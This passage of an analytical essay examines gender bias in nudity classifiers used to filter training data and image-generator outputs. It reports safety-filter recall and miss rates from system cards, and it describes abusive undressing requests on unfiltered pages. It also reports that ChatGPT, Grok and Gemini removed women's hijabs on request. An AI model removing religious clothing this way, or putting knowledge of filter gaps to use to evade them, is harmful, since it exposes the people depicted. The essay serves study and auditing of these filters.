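Mostaque's argument is a good reason to remove explicit pictures from an open model's training data, even if many other pictures are wrongly removed. But a low threshold is an imprecise way to protect children. Researchers later found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, including some that LAION's classifier had not tagged. They did so partly by matching files against records of known abuse images, which doesn't require software to judge how sexual a woman looks.

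### DataComp's two filters

The DataComp team applied a nudity filter and then, in its best-performing recipe, a second filter meant to select high-quality pictures. The second filter doesn't screen for nudity, but it also reduces the share of women, so it's easy to attribute one filter's effect to the other.

The team applied the nudity filter first. From about 16.8 billion downloaded pictures with captions, it removed those that its retrained classifier scored above 0.1 and those whose captions a text classifier flagged as toxic or sexual. It also removed copies of test images, then kept 12.8 billion pairs as a collection called CommonPool.

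*DataComp* chose its picture threshold by comparing its retrained classifier with Google's SafeSearch on the 40,000-picture sample. SafeSearch rated 3.5% of the pictures as likely or very likely "adult", while the classifier flagged 14.4%. At least three quarters of the classifier's flags were therefore on pictures that SafeSearch let through. At these rates, the classifier would remove about 2.4 billion of 16.8 billion pictures, and SafeSearch about 0.6 billion. *DataComp* also reports a false positive rate of 3.6% relative to Google, but the 14.4% and 3.5% figures imply a rate of at least 11%.

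Google's SafeSearch is a doubtful measure of bias, since it may share the classifier's faults. *DataComp* sensibly used only its "adult" rating and manually checked the pictures it rated as likely racy. These were harmless, "subjectively" suggestive but not explicit, or already in the adult group. *DataComp* gives no count, but this rare human check of the raciness rating suggests that a developer who deleted every racy picture would lose many harmless ones.

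The team tested its face detector for bias on a collection of faces sorted by demographic group, and the detector found the central face in every picture. The appendix on the nudity filter describes no similar test.

The quality filter uses CLIP to compare each picture with its caption and keeps the 30% of pairs that match best. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied it to a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool. They sampled 100,000 pictures, selected the roughly 11,000 in which Amazon's Rekognition found exactly one face, and used its gender and age labels. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%.

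That loss is larger than the nudity classifier would cause at the audit's MSCOCO rates, but smaller than it would cause at the GCC rates. LAION built its collections with the same kind of quality filter, so the data for Stable Diffusion 2 went through both filters. If the two filters acted independently and the GCC rates applied, they would reduce the share of women from 50% to about 42%.

The two filters may remove different women, though. The quality filter kept girls and young women at higher rates than boys and young men, but above the age of 20 it kept men at higher rates than women. LAION's nudity classifier wrongly flagged people aged 15 to 29 far more often than older people. A dataset that goes through both could lose older women to the quality filter and younger women to the nudity classifier.

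Hong and colleagues grouped the faces by how closely CLIP associated them with portraits of people who had reported their own race. The quality filter kept pictures in the Black group at the highest rate and those in the Asian group at the lowest. Within the Black group, it kept 35% of the pictures of men and 29% of the pictures of women.

None of these figures measures the effect of the nudity filter, because Hong and colleagues started from data that had already passed through it. The filter may have caused part of the surplus of men in CommonPool, or the surplus may come entirely from the web. Comparing the collection before and after the nudity filter would show whether the filter contributed.

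Hong and colleagues did find explicit material that had got past the nudity filter. They looked up the source websites of about 400,000 CommonPool pairs, using categories assigned by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Of these pairs, 4,104 came from sites in categories such as pornography, nudity and violence. The team read their captions and found 211 that were sexually explicit, of which 11 had also passed the quality filter. Extrapolating from this sample, they estimated that all of CommonPool contains between 6.3 and 7.2 million explicit captions.

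Hong and colleagues concluded that the NSFW filter "fails to remove sexually-explicit content". They showed this directly for captions but didn't examine the pictures, partly because a few captions contained words such as "schoolgirl" and the images might have been illegal. Some of the 211 pictures were probably explicit images that the image classifier missed, but others may have been harmless thumbnails or advertisements.

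A filter that deletes one picture in seven can still let explicit material through, and a stricter threshold would delete more harmless pictures without guaranteeing a clean dataset. Hong and colleagues suggest also removing everything from websites that Cloudflare lists as NSFW. The site list would miss explicit pictures on other sites, but it would not remove a news site's picture of a woman in a sports bra.

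### NVIDIA's NeMo Curator

NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's set of tools for preparing training data, still offers LAION's classifier, according to the documentation for version 26.04. The software downloads the classifier from LAION on first use and by default removes every picture that scores above 0.5. On the audit's photographs, this threshold would remove at least as many pictures of women as the audit's threshold of 0.7 did.

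NVIDIA advises developers to check a sample of scores before choosing a threshold, but its page on the filter doesn't mention comparing groups of people. Such a comparison would take little extra work. At the GCC rates, a sample of 200 harmless pictures of women and 200 of men would produce about 37 wrong flags for women and one for men. Detecting the smaller gap on MSCOCO would take about 1,000 pictures of each, which would produce roughly 51 wrong flags for women and 8 for men.

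The documentation shows that the classifier is available, but not how many developers use it or at what threshold. Hong and colleagues noted in 2024 that many companies didn't disclose how they collected their data, let alone how they filtered it. A developer could report a filter's effect without releasing any images, as OpenAI did in 2022 with its caption counts. Separate figures for each filter would also show which one caused a loss.

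## Nudity classifiers as filters on generated images

An image generator can still produce sexual pictures after its developer has removed most of them from the training data, so developers also check users' prompts and the generated images. Wrongly blocking a generated picture usually harms the user less than deleting a post, because the user can try again. But the block is harder to interpret than one on an uploaded photograph, because the picture comes from another model, which may itself treat women and men differently.

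### Stable Diffusion's original checker

The checker that came with Stable Diffusion examines only the finished picture, not the request. It measures the CLIP distance between the picture and 17 fixed phrases, and blacks out the picture if it is too close to any of them. If the generator produces a nude for someone who asked for a portrait of a lawyer, that person gets the same black rectangle as someone who asked for a nude.

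Some developers still rely on this checker. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report by the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Spaces, Hugging Face pages where anyone can run a model in a browser. In June 2026, the group collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task and used a language model to examine the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, typically Stable Diffusion's checker, and none showed a check on the request or an uploaded picture. The language model may have misread some of the code, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that most of these Spaces had no filter of their own.

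In the 2024 audit, CLIP-distance wrongly flagged 5.5% of women and 4.1% of men in one collection of web photographs. If the error rates were the same for generated pictures and the errors were independent, a filter using CLIP-distance would block at least one portrait in a batch of four harmless ones about 20% of the time for women and 15% for men. In practice, the errors would probably cluster, because pictures made from one prompt tend to look alike.

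### The layers in ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that screen the request before the image generator starts. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then checks any text and pictures that go into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a system that keeps these layers and adds a check that considers the request and the uploaded picture together. A request to change someone's outfit and a holiday photograph may each be harmless, but together they can produce a sexual picture of a real person who never agreed to it.

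To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce many kinds of forbidden pictures, including violent and sexual ones. OpenAI ran an automated grader ten times on each result and used the consensus. In "thinking" mode, the model reasons about the request before generating a picture.

| Mode | Pictures generated | Judged to break the rules | Of those, caught by the image check | Caught by the request check | Caught by either |
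|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 3,112 | 685 (22.0%) | 87.3% | 77.2% | 96.1% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 (6.7%) | 76.9% | 47.8% | 87.5% |

Thinking mode produced fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI had trained the model to turn such requests into permitted ones. The filters missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures that remained, perhaps because these were closer to what was permitted.

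These percentages measure recall, and the test gives no false positive rate. OpenAI reports that over 99% of outputs were "safe" in both modes, but that figure counts a harmless picture as safe even if the filters blocked it, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. In instant mode, the grader found no violation in 2,427 pictures. OpenAI could have reported how many of those the filters would have blocked, although that rate would apply only to pictures made from unusually provocative prompts.

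In the later card, the Sunburst version of Images 2.5 drew a permitted picture for 10.4% of the sexual prompts, blocked 89.1% and let a forbidden picture through for 0.52%. For the hate prompts, it drew a permitted picture for 87.7% and blocked 11.9%. The sexual prompts may have been more blatant. But if the system also tends to refuse borderline sexual requests instead of drawing something milder, a user whose harmless request it misclassifies gets no picture.

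Neither card breaks down its results by the gender or skin tone of the person depicted, and neither reports how often the filters block harmless requests. Splitting the existing test by gender would reveal little because the test appears to be small. The percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, in which case 0.52% would be a single picture.

The grader is also a problem, because taking ten judgements from one model does not remove a bias it shares with the filter. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

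### Why unequal blocking does not prove a biased filter

Suppose a company did publish the share of pictures it blocks for each gender, and the share was much higher for women. That could happen even with an even-handed filter. The calculation is the same as for DW's search results, with s as the share of a generator's pictures that are sexual:

blocked share = s × recall + (1 − s) × false positive rate

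Suppose the filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% for everyone. If 5% of the generator's pictures of women are sexual and 1% of its pictures of men, the filter blocks 5.45% of the women and 1.89% of the men. A biased filter could produce the same two percentages with a generator that treats women and men alike, as this invented example shows:

| 10,000 generated pictures | Sexual | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Total blocked |
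|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, in both cases | 100 | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Women, if the generator is biased | 500 | 450 | 95 | 545 |
| Women, if the filter is biased | 100 | 90 | 455 | 545 |

In the last row, the filter's false positive rate for women is 4.6% instead of 1%.

The company could tell whether the generator or the filter was at fault by having people look at 100 of the blocked pictures of women. About 83 would be sexual if the generator was at fault, and about 17 if the filter was. Users can't check this because they never see the blocked pictures, but researchers who run an open generator can save each picture with the filter's result.

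Equal blocking can also be misleading. If the generator made 500 sexual pictures of women and the filter still blocked 189 pictures of women, the same number as for men, it might have caught only 94 of the sexual ones (a recall of 19%) and wrongly blocked 95 harmless ones.

Someone who only wanted ordinary portraits of women has nearly three times as many pictures blocked whether the filter or the generator is biased, but the remedy depends on which one is biased. The company can retrain a biased filter or change its threshold. If the generator is biased, a looser filter would give the user sexual pictures they had not asked for, so the company has to change the generator.

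### Do generators sexualise women?

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* examined 26,400 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. The prompts asked for a front photo of a woman or a man, with a race and usually a trait such as "intelligent". The paper reports that the women more often had bare necks and shoulders or visible cleavage, whatever the trait. This was true of both versions, even though Stability AI had filtered pictures judged unsafe out of the training data for 2.1. The researchers compared bare skin by inspecting the pictures themselves and did not publish a count.

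*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* also used a nudity classifier, apparently NSFW-CNN, which flagged generated images of women more often than those of men, but this evidence is circular. At NSFW-CNN's error rates in the 2024 audit, a generator that made no sexual pictures would still seem to sexualise women several times as often as men. The audit counted only high "porn" scores, while the paper also counted "sexy" and "hentai", so the error could be larger in the paper's results.

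*Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026) traces some of the sexualisation to reward models, which score how good a generated picture is. Developers use them to choose pictures or to train generators. One reward model, PickScore, was trained on the choices of people who generated pictures in a web app and picked the ones they preferred.

The experiment began with pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". A generator makes each picture from random noise. The researchers adjusted that noise in small steps to raise the reward model's score, leaving the generator unchanged, and then compared the first picture with the last. When they optimised for PickScore, the share of pictures that a nudity classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men across three generators. Some of the women lost clothing or took up sexualised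 poses, although the prompts included neither.

Comparing each picture with its own starting point removes only some of the circularity. If the classifier wrongly flags a woman both before and after, the change is zero. But suppose a woman's score rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and a man's from 0.25 to 0.35. Both scores rise by 0.1, yet with a threshold of 0.5, only the woman's picture becomes flagged. The classifier in this study, made by Freepik, sorted pictures into four levels, and the researchers counted everything above the lowest as flagged, so a small change can easily cause a picture to be flagged.

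Their second measure is better evidence because it doesn't use a nudity classifier. For each visible person, they calculated bare skin below the face as a share of skin, clothing and hair combined. Optimising for PickScore raised this share 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Bare skin isn't always sexual, but the two measures gave similar results, so the classifier's bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

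This shows what PickScore rewards, but some commercial generators may behave differently. The effect also varied a lot between reward models, and the experiment tested only one way of using them.

Using human raters avoids classifier bias, though raters bring their own standards. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues had 60 women and non-binary people in the UK rate 1,200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. The prompts described people's appearance, such as their eyes or lips. Three people rated each picture on a six-point scale from safe to unsafe for work, and about 22% of the ratings were in the unsafe half. Freepik had trained F-Lite only on pictures labelled safe for work, but the ratings did not differ significantly between the two models.

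So generators produce sexualised pictures from prompts that don't ask for them, but it is unclear from the study whether this happens more to women. Dinkar and colleagues write that pictures of women generated from neutral prompts received lower ratings than pictures of several other groups, including men. But under the usual convention of the statistics software they used, the signs in their table mean that the pictures of women received higher ratings. The same doubt applies to their finding that unflattering prompts led to more sexualised pictures.

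### Testing refusals of harmless requests

A tester can check whether a filter wrongly refuses images of women more often than images of men by using pairs of harmless prompts that differ only in gender. One pair could show a woman or a man swimming in a lake, and another a woman or a man having a medical examination. Pairs that differ only in skin tone would test for skin-tone bias in the same way.

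When a system has several layers of checks, testers can locate the bias if the company reveals which layer refused. If the request check refuses a prompt for a picture of a woman but accepts the matching prompt for a man, the generator can't be responsible, because it hasn't produced an image yet. The check on uploaded pictures is also separate from the generator, so a tester could submit matched photographs, much as The Guardian's journalists did in 2023. At the last layer, which checks generated images, the generator and the classifier both affect the result, so someone has to look at the blocked pictures to separate their effects.

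To compare Images 2.5 with 2.0, OpenAI ran both on the same prompts and applied McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which the two systems gave different results. The same test works for pairs of prompts in which one describes a woman and the other a man. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, a filter refuses only the woman's prompt in 30 and only the man's in 10. If gender made no difference, each of these 40 refusals would be equally likely to be for the woman or the man, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 tests.

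Testers shouldn't rely on software to label the people in generated images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found that the gender classifier DeepFace correctly labeled only 51.1% of women's faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 with no trait in the prompt, compared with 99.6% of men's. A breakdown of blocked images based on such labels would count many women as men. Grouping images by the gender in the prompt avoids this, as long as the generator draws the person requested. Human annotators could check this on a sample.

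### Whom the filters protect

Women also suffer most of the harm when a filter misses something. Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces to measure what people try to do on unfiltered pages. For a week in 2026, the Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. After removing duplicates, the team had 1,081 submissions in 33 languages.

A vision-language model classified 73% of the 1,081 submissions as sexual, and the team checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in an uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Roughly 620 submissions, more than half of the total, were therefore requests to sexualise a woman in an uploaded picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable individuals, so few targeted celebrities.

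These shares probably don't apply to services such as ChatGPT. When other services refuse a request, people have a reason to look for pages without filters, which would raise the share of such requests there. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Still, the 95% is lopsided enough to affect any decision about thresholds.

If a service receives 1,000 requests of this kind, 950 of them aimed at women, loosening its filter so that recall falls from 90% to 80% for everyone would let through another 100 abusive pictures, 95 of them of women. The same change might also stop the filter from wrongly blocking thousands of harmless pictures of women. The benefits and harms would therefore both fall mainly on women, but often on different women. A user who is refused a picture of herself on a beach can complain, but a woman whose photo someone else uploaded may not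 know about the request.

European law also pushes developers to filter strictly. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that from December 2, 2026, the EU will ban AI systems designed to make sexual or intimate pictures of people without their consent, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against making such pictures. A developer worried about breaking this law has more reason to accept false positives than misses.

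A company could reduce the conflict by applying different rules to different tasks. Editing a photograph of a real person carries a risk that drawing an imaginary swimmer doesn't, so the company could refuse almost any edit that removes clothing from an uploaded photograph and still allow ordinary swimwear in pictures made from text alone. To distinguish these cases, a checker needs access to the upload and the request as well as the finished picture.

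### The hijab and the dress

What a company allows also depends on what it counts as exposure. In October 2026, The Guardian asked several AI assistants to alter AI-generated portraits. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), ChatGPT and xAI's Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT said that removing a hijab changes a head covering, while removing a dress would expose the body. Grok described removing the hijab as a fairly simple change of clothing or hair, and offered to replace the dress with underwear.

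Google's Gemini refused a direct request to remove the hijab in The Guardian's test, but complied in a repeat that the newspaper Arab News describes in *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images, Guardian finds*. Anthropic's Claude, which can't edit images, replied that it would refuse in any case. These attempts are too few to show how often each assistant would comply.

ChatGPT's removal of head coverings does not seem to be specific to Muslims or to women. *AI отказва да сваля рокля, но маха хиджаб*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, reports that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh's turban and a nun's head covering. The simplest explanation is a rule about bare skin or nudity that doesn't count hair. For a woman who covers her hair for religious reasons, that rule leaves out the exposure she objects to. When questioned further, ChatGPT wrote that showing her hair could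 violate her privacy or religious practice.

The assistants' explanations for refusing are weaker evidence than their actions, because a chatbot can give a plausible reason without any record of which part of the system refused. The refusal may have come from the language model rather than an image filter. A tester could find out whether the rule also depends on sex by asking the same assistants to remove the shirt from an image of a man and from an image of a woman.

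As in the dispute over raciness, a few companies are applying their own idea of undress to users around the world. A stricter nudity filter wouldn't help the woman in the hijab, because it would still give her uncovered hair a low score. The companies would need a separate rule about removing religious clothing.

### Older classifiers and models that apply a written policy

The error rates of older classifiers can't be applied to a model like OpenAI's monitor. Even among the older classifiers, the gender gap in the 2024 audit varied widely on the same photographs.

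A multimodal model should avoid some of the old mistakes more easily. A classifier that outputs a single nudity score cannot make an exception for medical pictures, but a multimodal model can consider both a request for a leaflet on breast examinations and a policy that permits it. It should also be less likely than CLIP-distance to mistake a doughnut for nudity, because it can identify the object and compare it with the policy. These expectations are reasonable, but the system cards contain no results that would confirm them.

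The likely causes of the gender gap could persist, though. Multimodal models also learn from pictures and text, and if the text sexualises women, a model may learn that association before it is given a policy. Developers then train it further on examples of right and wrong decisions. If the people or models that judged those examples were stricter about women, the model being trained can learn the same standard. A written policy against "sexually suggestive" pictures doesn't prevent this, because the model still has to decide which pictures are suggestive.

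Judging intent could also introduce a bias that the older classifiers didn't have. Suppose a service receives 1,000 vaguely worded requests to change the clothes in photographs of women, and 100 of them are attempts to sexualise the person. It receives another 1,000 for photographs of men, and 5 of those are such attempts. A monitor that refuses whenever the risk exceeds 5%, and can estimate the risk only from gender, would refuse every request about a woman and none about a man. It would stop 100 abusive edits and block 900 harmless ones. Its risk estimates would be accurate, but women who wanted to try on a jacket in their own photographs still couldn't use the service.

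A request that names the jacket, or a reliable sign that the user is the person in the photograph, would separate many of the 900 from the 100. OpenAI uses the first kind of information when it checks the request and the upload together. It could measure whether this check refuses harmless edits of women more often than harmless edits of men by using the paired prompts described above with pictures of adults who had agreed to take part.
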